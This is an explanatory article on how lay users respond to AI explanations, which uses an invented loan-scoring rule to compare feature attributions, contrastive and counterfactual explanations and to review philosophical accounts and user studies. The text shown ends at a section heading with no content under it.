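# What users prefer in AI explanations: short contrastive answers, plain language and how satisfaction is measured

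## What is an AI explanation, and who is it for?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An early burst of work in the 1980s dealt with explanation in expert systems. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the later revival to ethical concerns about AI and users' lack of trust in it. In a typical case, a bank's automated system refuses someone a loan, and the applicant asks why. The bank could explain the decision with a sentence, a list of factors, a chart or the scoring rule itself. Researchers want to know which form people without technical training prefer, and whether they learn anything from it.

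An invented bank keeps the arithmetic small. Its system computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in job

with income and debt in units of 10,000, and it approves any application that scores 8 or more. The applicant earns 40,000, owes 10,000 and has spent 2 years in the job, so the score is 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, one point short. Real systems are far more complicated, and usually nobody can read the reason for a decision off them. Here everything is visible, which makes it possible to check an explanation against the rule that it describes.

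### What a feature attribution tells the applicant

A common kind of explanation in XAI is the feature attribution, a list of numbers saying how much each input pushed the decision one way or the other. The numbers need a starting point, or baseline. Suppose that the bank compares the applicant with its average approved applicant:

| Input | Applicant | Average approved applicant | Contribution to the score |
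|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | 50,000 | 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 |
| Debt | 10,000 | 5,000 | −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Score | 7 | 11.5 | −4.5 |

The contributions account for the whole distance between the two scores. With a rule that only adds and subtracts, this is all there is to it. In most machine-learning models, however, the effect of one input depends on the others, and the usual remedy is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe as the de facto standard for attribution. The procedure starts from the baseline and swaps in the applicant's own values one at a time. It records how much the score moves when, say, income goes in, repeats this for every possible order of swapping, and takes the average. In symbols, the contribution of input i is

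φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S go in before i. For the invented loan, swapping in income moves the score by −2 in all six orders, so the average is −2 as well. SHAP, the best-known software for the purpose, estimates these values for models with too many inputs to try every combination.

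The scoring rule does not determine which baseline to use, and the choice matters a good deal. If the baseline is applicants who only just passed, their averages might be an income of 45,000, a debt of 15,000 and 4 years in the job, for a score of 8.5. Compared with them, the refused applicant's income contributes −1, time in the job −2, and debt +1.5. Debt now counts in the applicant's favour instead of against them, although neither the applicant nor the rule has changed.

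American lenders who refuse credit must disclose their principal reasons, and they can use such a comparison to select them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accepts several methods in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Under the first method, the invented bank would name time in the job, then income, and leave out debt.

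Now suppose that the refusal letter includes the numbers in the table. The applicant can see that income counted most heavily, but the rest is harder to interpret. The numbers are points of a score that the applicant has never seen. They add up to −4.5, the distance from an average approved applicant. The applicant was refused for scoring 7, one point below the pass mark of 8, but the list includes neither the pass mark nor that gap. One more year in the job would have closed the gap, even though time in the job has the smallest number of the three. The minus signs are also easy to misread, because the one beside income means that income was low and the one beside debt means that debt was high.

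In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) observed this mistake in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card before and had no training in machine learning. They showed the participants SHAP attributions for an invented customer asking for a higher card limit. All nine ranked the inputs correctly and could tell which ones had lowered the score. But four also took the numbers as a guide to what would happen if an input rose, and three took them as a guide to what the customer should change. One participant reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". In the loan example, following that advice would mean borrowing more, and another 10,000 of debt would lower the score from 7 to 4. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the error is, but the participants who made it had understood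 what the chart displayed and then inferred something it did not show.

Better-educated readers also have trouble. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) is an expert focus study on explanations under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. One participant found a SHAP plot "too difficult for me", though another thought such plots made the model understandable.

### One decision or the whole system

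The attribution in the letter concerns one applicant. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) calls this a local explanation, as opposed to a global explanation, which describes how the model works overall. If the bank printed its scoring rule in the letter, that would be a perfect global explanation, since the applicant could work out the result for anybody. Real models are too large to print in a letter. Even the small model trained for a loan-approval experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) consists of 100 decision trees.

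This difference has come up in court. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment by the Court of Justice of the EU, states that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to give the customer local information, such as how far different data would have led to a different result.

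Local explanations carry the risk that readers will apply them to cases they don't cover. Xuan and colleagues also showed nine participants curves of how one customer's score would change as a single input varied, and all nine assumed that the same trends held for other customers. That assumption would be harmless under the invented rule, where a year in the job adds one point for everyone, but it may well be false in a model whose inputs interact.

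### Who is asking

An explanation that doesn't help the applicant may still help someone else. A developer wants to find out where the model goes wrong and can use thousands of attributions. A loan officer is a domain expert who knows lending but not machine learning, and has to decide whether to follow the system's recommendation in a particular case. A regulator checks whether the bank is complying with the law. The applicant is a lay user, someone who uses or is affected by an AI system and has no training in how it works. The applicant wants either to contest the refusal or to get a different result next time. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports similar differences in needs.

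*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors look for may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. The American rules on credit refusals are an example. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A letter reading "income, debt, time in job" would give an inspector something to check without telling the applicant which of the three was too high or too low, or by how much.

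Developers are also poorly placed to decide what the applicant needs. Miller argues that the experts who understand decision-making models best are the wrong people to judge how useful an explanation is to lay users. The remaining options are to ask the users or test them.

### What lay users are said to want

The common view of lay users consists of five claims. The first is that people want contrast, so a loan applicant wants to hear only what made the bank refuse the loan rather than approve it. The second is that they want brevity, meaning one or two reasons instead of the full list, and the third is that they want plain words instead of scores and technical terms. The fourth is that they want tailoring, so a first-time borrower and a retired accountant would receive different answers. The fifth, which concerns method, is that an explanation has worked if users say they are satisfied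 with it.

Miller's review of philosophy and psychology is the usual source for the claims about contrast and selection, and the idea that explainers adjust to what their listeners already believe. The case for brevity seems to have arisen independently in practice, since the CFPB commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. But findings about how people explain things to one another do not establish what they want from a bank's software, or whether they would benefit from getting it.

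### What a study can measure

User studies of explanations measure at least three things that are easily confused: what users prefer, what they understand, and how well they make decisions.

Preference is the easiest measure to collect. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) includes a typical question. Kate's bank has accepted her loan, and participants read two versions of the feedback an official might give her. In version A, the official tells her that the bank would have accepted the loan even with a duration of 55 months. Version B adds "because your Amount is $2063". Participants then pick the version that is more useful to the customer. Their choice shows which version they prefer for Kate, but not whether they could predict what the bank would do with the next applicant.

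Researchers can test whether people understand a system by asking them to predict its decisions. In the loan example, they could describe a new applicant with an income of 60,000, a debt of 20,000 and one year in the job, and ask what the system will decide. The score is 12 − 6 + 1 = 7, so the system would refuse this applicant too. Someone who has learned only that income matters most will probably get this wrong, even if the explanation seemed clear. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies, therefore separates subjective understanding, which users report, from objective understanding, which researchers test. Explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding and mixed effects on objective understanding. Satisfaction ratings, such as those from the widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale, are also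 self-reports, so they should be grouped with preference rather than tested understanding.

Two recent experiments found that the quality of users' decisions changed independently of their opinions of the explanations. In one, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, complete 3,735 reviews of risk cases, either without an explanation or with one of eight versions of the Shapley value. No version reliably made the analysts more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50 to 60 per cent. The choice of baseline affected how clear the analysts found the explanations, and a baseline of zero for every input did especially badly.

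Cau and Spano found the opposite mismatch in an experiment where 288 online participants approved or rejected loan requests with different kinds of help. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Participants found these less understandable but made more accurate decisions with them. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy. Both experiments asked participants to judge other people's cases as a lender would. For a refused applicant, a good decision would mean choosing a next step that leads to approval or recognising grounds for a complaint, which neither experiment measured.

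Such studies mostly measure opinions with Likert scales, on which participants mark how much they agree with a statement. Cau and Spano used "The AI explanation provided was easy to understand", with answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Many questionnaires include several statements on one theme and average the answers, as *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) does on a seven-point scale. Averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has measured, and people with the same opinion may mark different numbers. Some analysts therefore use statistical models that rely only on the order of the answers, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did for confidence.

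Differences in how people use the scale also affect a study's comparisons. In a between-subjects design, separate groups each see one version. Such studies need many participants because the groups differ by chance. Cau and Spano had six groups, one for each kind of help, and calculated that they needed 286 participants. In a within-subjects design, the same people judge several versions, so a generous rater is generous to all of them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used this design and assigned the versions at random. Cau and Spano's study also combined the two designs, since each participant saw only one kind of help but saw both cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

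Asking the same people to judge each version is efficient, but it can change what they notice. Earlier versions influence how people judge later ones, and when two versions appear side by side, as in Kate's case, the extra clause in the longer one is obvious. Real applicants get only one letter from the bank, and a reader who had seen only the shorter version might not have felt that anything was missing.

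## Why would people ask "why this rather than that", and how is it answered?

The claim that lay users want contrastive explanations began as a claim about explanation in general. Philosophers developed it mainly in the 1980s, while trying to define what people are asking for when they ask "why". Psychologists ran experiments on it, and Miller's review later applied it to AI.

### Lewis on causal histories

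Philosophers started from the idea that every event has more causes than anyone could list. *Causal Explanation*, a 1986 essay by David Lewis, gives the example of a car crash brought about by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash, so the list includes the driver's bad upbringing, the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis calls the whole structure the event's causal history, and argues that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history".

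If every explanation is partial, leaving things out is not in itself a fault. Lewis lists other ways to explain badly. The information may be false, already known to the recipient, more than they can handle, or about a part of the history they don't care about. People who ask why therefore have good reason to indicate which part they want, and "rather than" is one way to do it.

Lewis illustrates this with his own trip to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes of the trip. But it would equally have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. On this account, a contrastive answer gives a cause of what happened that would not have been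 part of the alternative's history if the alternative had happened.

The refused loan has a long causal history too, including the application form, the pass mark, the programmer who wrote the scoring rule and the applicant's three inputs. If an applicant asks why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, telling them that they applied doesn't help, because an approval would have required an application as well. Lewis also counts negative information as explanatory. An applicant who suspects that their postcode counted against them would learn something about the history of the refusal if the bank wrote to tell them that postcodes played no part.

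### Lipton's difference condition

Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, objects in *Making a Difference* that Lewis's test is too easy to pass. If Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would pass the test, because it helped to bring him to Monash and would not have helped to bring him to Oxford. But it would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

Lewis's test also has trouble when the question concerns two different people. In Lipton's example, Smith develops paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. The fact (what happened) is Smith's paresis, and the foil (the alternative the asker has in mind) is paresis in Jones. If both men had untreated syphilis, Smith's infection cannot explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis. The infection still passes Lewis's test, because it would not have been a cause of paresis in Jones.

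Lipton's remedy is to require an actual difference between the two cases. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) quotes his difference condition from an earlier paper of his. The condition requires the explainer to cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event" in the case where Q did not occur. In other words, the answer is something that helped to cause the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Lipton models this on the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century rule for experiments. An investigator compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one, and infers that this difference is a cause.

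The invented bank makes the condition easy to apply. Give the applicant two neighbours, each of whom differs from them in a single input:

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 7 | Refused |
| Neighbour with less debt | 40,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 8.5 | Approved |
| Neighbour with more income | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 9 | Approved |

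Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused them and not the neighbour who has less debt but the same income. The applicant's modest income contributed to the refusal, but it doesn't explain why the neighbour was treated differently, so the answer is debt. If the applicant asks instead about the neighbour who has more income but the same debt, the answer is income. Both answers are true of the same refusal under the same rule.

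A foil has much the same effect as the baseline in a feature attribution. If the baseline is the neighbour with less debt, debt contributes −1.5 and the other two inputs contribute zero. This is the same answer as Lipton's, but quantified. If the baseline is the average approved applicant, the attribution compares the applicant with a hypothetical person they didn't ask about.

Lipton also offers a reason why people use foils. Someone answering a plain "why did this happen?" might consider what would have been different earlier if the event had not happened, but there are usually far too many possibilities. A famine in India might not have happened if there had been no drought, or if the government had stocked enough food. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the lack of food reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries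 with a drought. The foil holds fixed everything the two cases share, even if the asker doesn't know what that is. An applicant who asks about a neighbour's case for comparison holds the scoring rule and the pass mark fixed without having seen either.

Foils are also useful in practice. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke. Even a complete explanation of the smoke may not help the owner much, because many causes of the smoke also make the car run, and removing one might just stop the engine. Explaining why the car is smoking instead of running normally would be more helpful, since that would probably identify the part that needs repair. Refused applicants who want to know what to fix are in a similar position.

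The difference condition has gaps, some of which Lipton points out himself. Two real cases seldom differ in only one respect, and he leaves open what to cite when they differ in several, especially if the differences work against each other. Take a third neighbour, who earns 50,000, owes 15,000 and has spent 3 years in the job. The score is 10 − 4.5 + 3 = 8.5, so the bank approves. This neighbour has a higher income and a longer time in the job than the applicant, but also more debt. The applicant would have scored 9 with the neighbour's income alone and 8 with the neighbour's time in the job alone, so either would have been enough. But the neighbour needed both because of the heavier debt, and would have scored 6.5 without the extra income and 7.5 without the extra year. It isn't obvious whether the bank should cite income, time in the job or both, or whether it should mention the debt.

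Lavelle and colleagues argue that when an explanation cites something that did not happen, the particular question and its context determine which absences count. For example, milk goes off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The milk would have kept just as well if the Queen had put it back, but nobody accepts her omission as the explanation. Similarly, a bank could truthfully write that no rich aunt had paid off the applicant's debt. A person can usually tell which absences are relevant, but a program that lists missing inputs needs a rule for selecting them.

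### Miller's four findings

Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and presented a smaller selection of them. He identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know.

Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one event happened instead of another, even if they mention only the event itself. The evidence includes an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described a set of robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a certain category. Those who described the robots mentioned significantly more features, whereas those who explained picked out the features that set one category apart from another. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the example of a program that labels a photograph as a crow. A list of the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour might explain the label. But someone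 who asks why it is a crow instead of a magpie has already seen that it is a bird, and only needs to hear about differences such as the magpie's white markings. The foil, in this case the magpie, helps the explainer see what the asker doesn't know.

Miller's review also found that people select explanations in a biased way. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and settle for one or two of its many causes. Kahneman and Tversky gave participants a short story about a Mr Jones who dies in a collision, with a causal chain of over 20 events and 30 causes. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", participants who had read that he took an unusual route home tended to change the route, while those who had read that he left work early tended to change the time. Other experiments found a preference for intentional actions over accidents and natural events. The preference for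 unusual causes fits the contrastive account quite well. People say that the Challenger space shuttle exploded because of faulty seals and don't mention the oxygen in the air, probably because successful launches, the unspoken foil, had oxygen too.

By "probabilities probably don't matter", Miller means that a statistical generalisation is a poor answer unless a cause comes with it. He does not mean that an explanation may be improbable or false. A student who asks why they got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50 per cent. They might accept a reason why most students did badly, but a reason why they themselves did would be better. This advice is harder to follow with machine learning. Income helped to cause the invented bank's refusal because it is in the scoring rule. But a model trained on past loans would use income because people with higher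 incomes had repaid more often. If the applicant then asks why income matters, that correlation may be all the bank can offer.

Finally, Miller found that explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another through conversation or other interaction, and adjusts it to what they think the other person believes. Of the four findings, this one most strongly supports tailoring explanations.

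Most of this evidence is about people explaining things to people. Participants read invented stories about accidents and illnesses, sorted unfamiliar objects into categories or rated other people's explanations, and only a few of the studies involved an AI system. Miller argues that people will expect a machine to explain itself as a person would, because viewers in a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel described moving shapes as if they had beliefs and intentions. That seems reasonable for a robot that fetches coffee, but it is less clear for a credit score, which few applicants would imagine to have intentions.

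Studies of what people ask software provide somewhat closer evidence. Miller's later paper cites two from 2009. Lim and Dey found that "why not?" questions were important to users of applications that adapt to their surroundings, and Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual pilot particularly sought information about contrast cases. MYCIN, an early expert system, had a function for answering "why didn't you do X?" So people do sometimes ask machines contrastive questions, but these studies do not show whether they would choose a contrastive answer over a fuller one.

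### Is every why-question contrastive?

In the strong version of Miller's first finding, anyone who asks why something happened is always asking why it happened rather than something else. Many philosophers hold this view, known as contrastivism, and many others reject it.

The usual argument for contrastivism is that plain why-questions are ambiguous. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells a story in which a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. Contrastivists hold that the priest's words did not pose a definite question until somebody supplied the foil, and that the same is true of any other "why?".

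Their opponents try to translate contrastive questions into plain ones. The simplest proposal is that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P, and why not Q?" Gijsbers discusses a counterexample from Lipton, who went to see *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also playing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. But it doesn't explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If the contrastive question can have an answer when the plain one has none, it can't contain the plain one as a part.

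Hitchcock's better translation adds an assumption by asking why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, given that he saw one of the two plays. This handles the theatre example, but Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, doubts that a question with this assumption is still non-contrastive, since the assumption limits the possible answers just as a foil does.

Contrastivism also faces a counterexample, in which someone sees a piece of copper burn and asks why there is a green flame. They want to know just that, not why the flame is green rather than yellow or why there is a flame rather than none. Contrastivists can insist that the foil is "no green flame", but Gijsbers finds this ad hoc because such a foil rules nothing out and only restates the original question.

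His own solution is to treat contrastive explanations as parts of a full one. A full explanation of the green flame would cover every way in which there might have failed to be a green flame here and now, and each foil picks out part of that explanation. No one ever gives a full explanation, since it would need the whole causal history that Lewis described. On this view both sides are partly right, and their remaining dispute is about how to use the word "explanation". Shan objects that if people never give a non-contrastive explanation, and if everyday answers involve several contrasts at once, the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations may not be much use for analysing explanation.

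Lewis's treatment of chance is a reason to distinguish plain why-questions from contrastive ones, because a plain question can have an answer when the contrastive one does not. Suppose a bank draws one application in a hundred at random and has an employee check it by hand. An applicant whose application is drawn can learn why the bank checked it, because the draw has a causal history, which includes the bank's policy of random checks. But they cannot learn why their application was drawn rather than their neighbour's. Lewis would say there is nothing to learn, since the history up to the draw would have been the same if the neighbour's had been drawn.

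For software, the dispute matters less than the ambiguity that started it. An applicant who asks "why?" may have any of several foils in mind, and a correct answer to the wrong one will be as unhelpful as Sutton's. Other people may have no foil in mind. Miller himself reports a proposal by Van Bouwel and Weber that people ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened. A contrastive answer would also be inadequate for an auditor who wants to see every factor in the bank's decision, because it leaves out whatever the applicant shares with a neighbour.

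### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation for the refused loan could be "If your debt had been 6,000, the bank would have approved your application." The score would then have been 8 − 1.8 + 2 = 8.2. People often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, but the two kinds of explanation have different contents. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes contrastive questions, which ask why something was done, from counterfactual questions, which are hypotheticals about something that was not done.

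If the applicant is compared with the neighbour who has less debt, a contrastive explanation would cite the applicant's debt of 10,000, but not how far it would have to fall. The counterfactual explanation gives an amount but doesn't compare the applicant with anyone. The two explanations can also name different inputs. If the applicant asks about the neighbour with more income, the contrastive explanation cites income, while the counterfactual explanation is still that a debt of 6,000 would have secured the loan.

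In his later paper, Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions are really counterfactual, because they don't explicitly use the difference between the fact and the foil. As of 2020, he knew of no work in explainable AI on comparing two actual cases, as with the neighbours. He thought there was demand for it. Some clinicians using an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care had asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

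Programs usually find counterfactual explanations by searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The program starts from the applicant's values, alters them, and runs the altered application through the system. It discards any version that the system still refuses, and from the rest it keeps the one closest to the original. For the invented bank, the task is to find the altered application x′ that minimises

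d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ subject to score(x′) ≥ 8

where x is the original application and the sum runs over the inputs. The divisor sᵢ is the typical spread of input i among applicants, and it is there because 1,000 in debt and one year in a job have no common unit. The program never has to look inside the system, since it needs only the decisions. This is part of the appeal. Miller cites an argument by Wachter and colleagues from 2017 that such explanations allow people to understand and contest a decision without anyone having to open up the mechanism behind it.

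There may be more than one smallest change. The applicant is one point short and could gain that point by changing a single input, either earning 5,000 more, owing about 3,333 less or spending another year in the job. If the typical spreads are 15,000 for income, 10,000 for debt and 3 years for time in the job, each change is exactly one third of a spread, so the three tie. Mixtures tie as well, such as half of the extra income together with half of the debt reduction. Ties arise because an input that counts for little in the score may also vary a lot between people, so a large change to it is small relative to its spread.

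A different measure of distance would break the tie. If the program squares the scaled changes, adds them up and takes the square root, as with distances on a map, a single application is closest, with about 1,667 more income, 1,111 less debt and four more months in the job. That change is smaller by the new measure, but it is harder to put in a sentence and no easier to act on. Designers therefore add further rules, for instance that the answer should change as few inputs as possible, or only those the applicant can influence. Each rule favours some of the true answers over others, as the choice of baseline did for attributions. With a complicated model, the program generally can't try every possible change, so its answer may not be the closest one.

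### Winikoff's method: the foil as a filter

A contrastive explanation is easier to compute when a system already stores its reasons in a readable form. Winikoff works with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose actions using explicit goals and conditions. A belief is a condition the program has recorded as true or false, and a desire is a goal. The program also has preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings, that rank one option above another. Its options form a tree. At some points in the tree the program must carry out every branch below, and at others it picks one.

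His running example is an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It has three options:

- The kitchen has free coffee of low quality, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's.
- Ann's office has decent free coffee, but Ann has to be in.
- The shop has good coffee, which costs money.

This time Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Someone asks why it got its own card.

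To build a full explanation, the program collects three kinds of reasons:

1. **Goals.** It climbs the tree from the action and collects the goals above it. It skips the points where it merely had to pick a branch, because "get coffee" is less informative than "get kitchen coffee".
2. **Beliefs.** It collects the conditions that made the action possible, including the preconditions of actions it had already carried out, except for those that it had brought about itself. It also collects the conditions whose failure ruled out other options, such as Ann's being in.
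3. **Preferences.** Wherever another branch was available and the agent didn't take it, the program adds that it preferred the branch it took.

This produces six reasons. If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the program uses the foil as a filter on them. It removes any goal or branch condition that lies above both actions in the tree, since these would have applied to either card. For rejected options and preferences, it keeps only those from the point where the paths to the two actions divide, or from below that point. Two of the six reasons are left:

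| Reason in the full explanation | With the colleague's card as foil |
|---|---|
| Goal: get kitchen coffee | Removed, as both cards serve this goal |
| Belief: the agent's own card is available | Kept |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Removed, as it is a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Removed, as it bears only on where to get coffee |
| Preference: own card over a colleague's | Kept |
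| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Removed, as it bears only on where to get coffee |

The filter only approximates Lipton's condition. It removes the preconditions of all earlier actions, whether or not they relate to the foil. Winikoff justifies this by a principle of conversation that someone who asks about a particular action implies it was the first to surprise them, so the answer need not defend the earlier ones. The filter also keeps every precondition of the action itself, even one that the foil shares. If the agent had to be at its desk to pick up either card, "I was at my desk" would stay in the answer, though Lipton's condition would exclude it.

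Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to find out how much the filter shortens explanations in general. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, was at most five levels deep, and had up to five branches at any point. He chose these settings to resemble a tree from earlier research on explaining such agents. For every action in every tree, the program generated a run that led to the action, then counted the reasons in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each possible foil. Once full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same size, so the filter removed a growing share of the reasons. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

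This result fits how the filter works. A full explanation gathers reasons all the way up the tree, whereas a contrastive one starts where the fact and the foil diverge, which may be close to the action however large the tree is. The test measured length in reasons rather than words, and no one read the explanations, although Winikoff ran a separate study with human participants. The method also requires a program whose goals and preferences can be read directly. A neural network that scores loan applications has no such tree, so anyone explaining its decisions would first have to work out the reasons for them.

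### When nobody names the foil

People often leave the foil, the "rather than that" part of the question, unsaid. In Miller's example, someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" and is told "because she was hot". This answer works if the asker expected her to leave the door closed. It fails if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Listeners are good at inferring the foil from wording and tone. Miller suggests they could also look for an alternative whose history is largely similar to that of what happened, since Lipton says a contrastive question only makes sense if the two histories are similar.

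Winikoff's program considers every foil that the agent could have chosen at a branching point on the way to the action, rather than guessing which one the asker has in mind. It removes a reason only if the filter would remove it for all of those foils. The asker therefore gets every reason their own foil calls for, as long as the program considered that foil. However, the answer can end up no shorter than the unfiltered one. In the coffee example, the agent could have gone to the shop instead of getting its own card. The filter keeps all six reasons for that foil because the paths to the two actions divide at the first choice, so the combined answer also contains all six.

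The test on random trees measured the answers to one named foil at a time, so it does not show how often this happens. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves. The coffee agent gives two reasons when asked why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, but six when asked only why it got its own card.

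## Do users prefer contrastive answers?

Miller argues that people seem wired to process contrasts, so laypeople would find contrastive explanations "more intuitive and more valuable" than complete ones. Contrastive explanations are also shorter, which is another reason to expect people to like them. Experiments with software have had mixed results, partly because some measured which answers people prefer and others measured what people can do with them.

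### Two earlier experiments

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports an early experiment in which more than 200 participants saw examples of a system at work, with different types of automatically generated explanations, and then took a test on how it worked. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, although participants still performed adequately. This result fits poorly with the common view that favors contrastive answers, but it doesn't refute it. A "why not" answer can address just the outcome that didn't happen, whereas a contrastive explanation has to say what separates that outcome from the one that did.

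Omeiza and colleagues (2021) studied explanations of autonomous driving. According to Winikoff, they found that participants who received contrastive explanations did not differ significantly in understanding from those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. That seems plausible, since assigning blame involves comparing what the car did with what it could have done instead.

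### Winikoff's pancake robot and rescue drone

Winikoff, whose coffee agent appeared in the previous section, also asked people directly which kind of answer they preferred. He recruited adults through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check, such as a question on whether the system could hypnotise mice with its eyes, and another 27 whose short and long answers about trust were inconsistent. This left 104. The second exclusion is a slight concern because trust was also one of the outcomes.

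Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. Winikoff randomly assigned them to receive a full explanation of each action, a contrastive explanation, or no explanation. After each scenario, participants said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should, and those who had read an explanation rated it. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations of all six actions side by side and marked a preference from 1 (strongly prefer the full one) to 5 (strongly prefer the contrastive one).

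| Action | Reasons in the contrastive answer | Further reasons in the full answer | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | It has not collected the ingredients or everything it needs, wants to do so, and wants to make pancakes | Contrastive (median 4) |
| 2. Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | It wants to make pancake mix and pancakes | Contrastive (median 4) |
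| 3. Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | The first side is ready, and it wants to cook and make pancakes | Full (median 2) |
| 4. Drone moves towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Its battery is low, it has a goal to support search and rescue, and it has no new requests | Full (median 2) |
| 5. Drone gives supplies to a responder | It is with the responder, is holding the supplies and still has to deliver them | It has a task to guide the responder and a goal to support search and rescue, its battery is not low, and it has no new requests | No clear preference |
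| 6. Drone moves towards the depot | It is not holding the supplies and is not at the depot | As in 5, and it still has to deliver the supplies | Divided |

The preferences in the first four scenarios were statistically significant and would remain so after correcting for six tests. In the sixth scenario, participants split into two clusters, each favouring a different version.

In the survey, Winikoff always put the full explanation first and the contrastive one second. If people tend to favour whichever text they read first, or last, this may have shifted all the preferences in one direction. Order alone can't explain why the preference reversed between the second and third scenarios, because it was the same in both. But it could have affected how strong the preferences were, and perhaps which way the close cases went. The wording may also have mattered, because in both delivery scenarios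 the full explanation refers to a task of guiding the responder, although the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies.

The separate groups' ratings look quite different from the preferences. Perceived quality did not differ significantly between full and contrastive explanations in any scenario, and neither did opinions on whether the level of detail was right. This is clearest in the third scenario, where participants who could compare the two texts preferred the full one, but those who had read only that the robot had a spatula rated their explanation's quality about the same as those who had read the full version. With about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the results fit the idea that people notice a missing reason mainly when they see the longer text next to the shorter one.

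### Trust in the two machines

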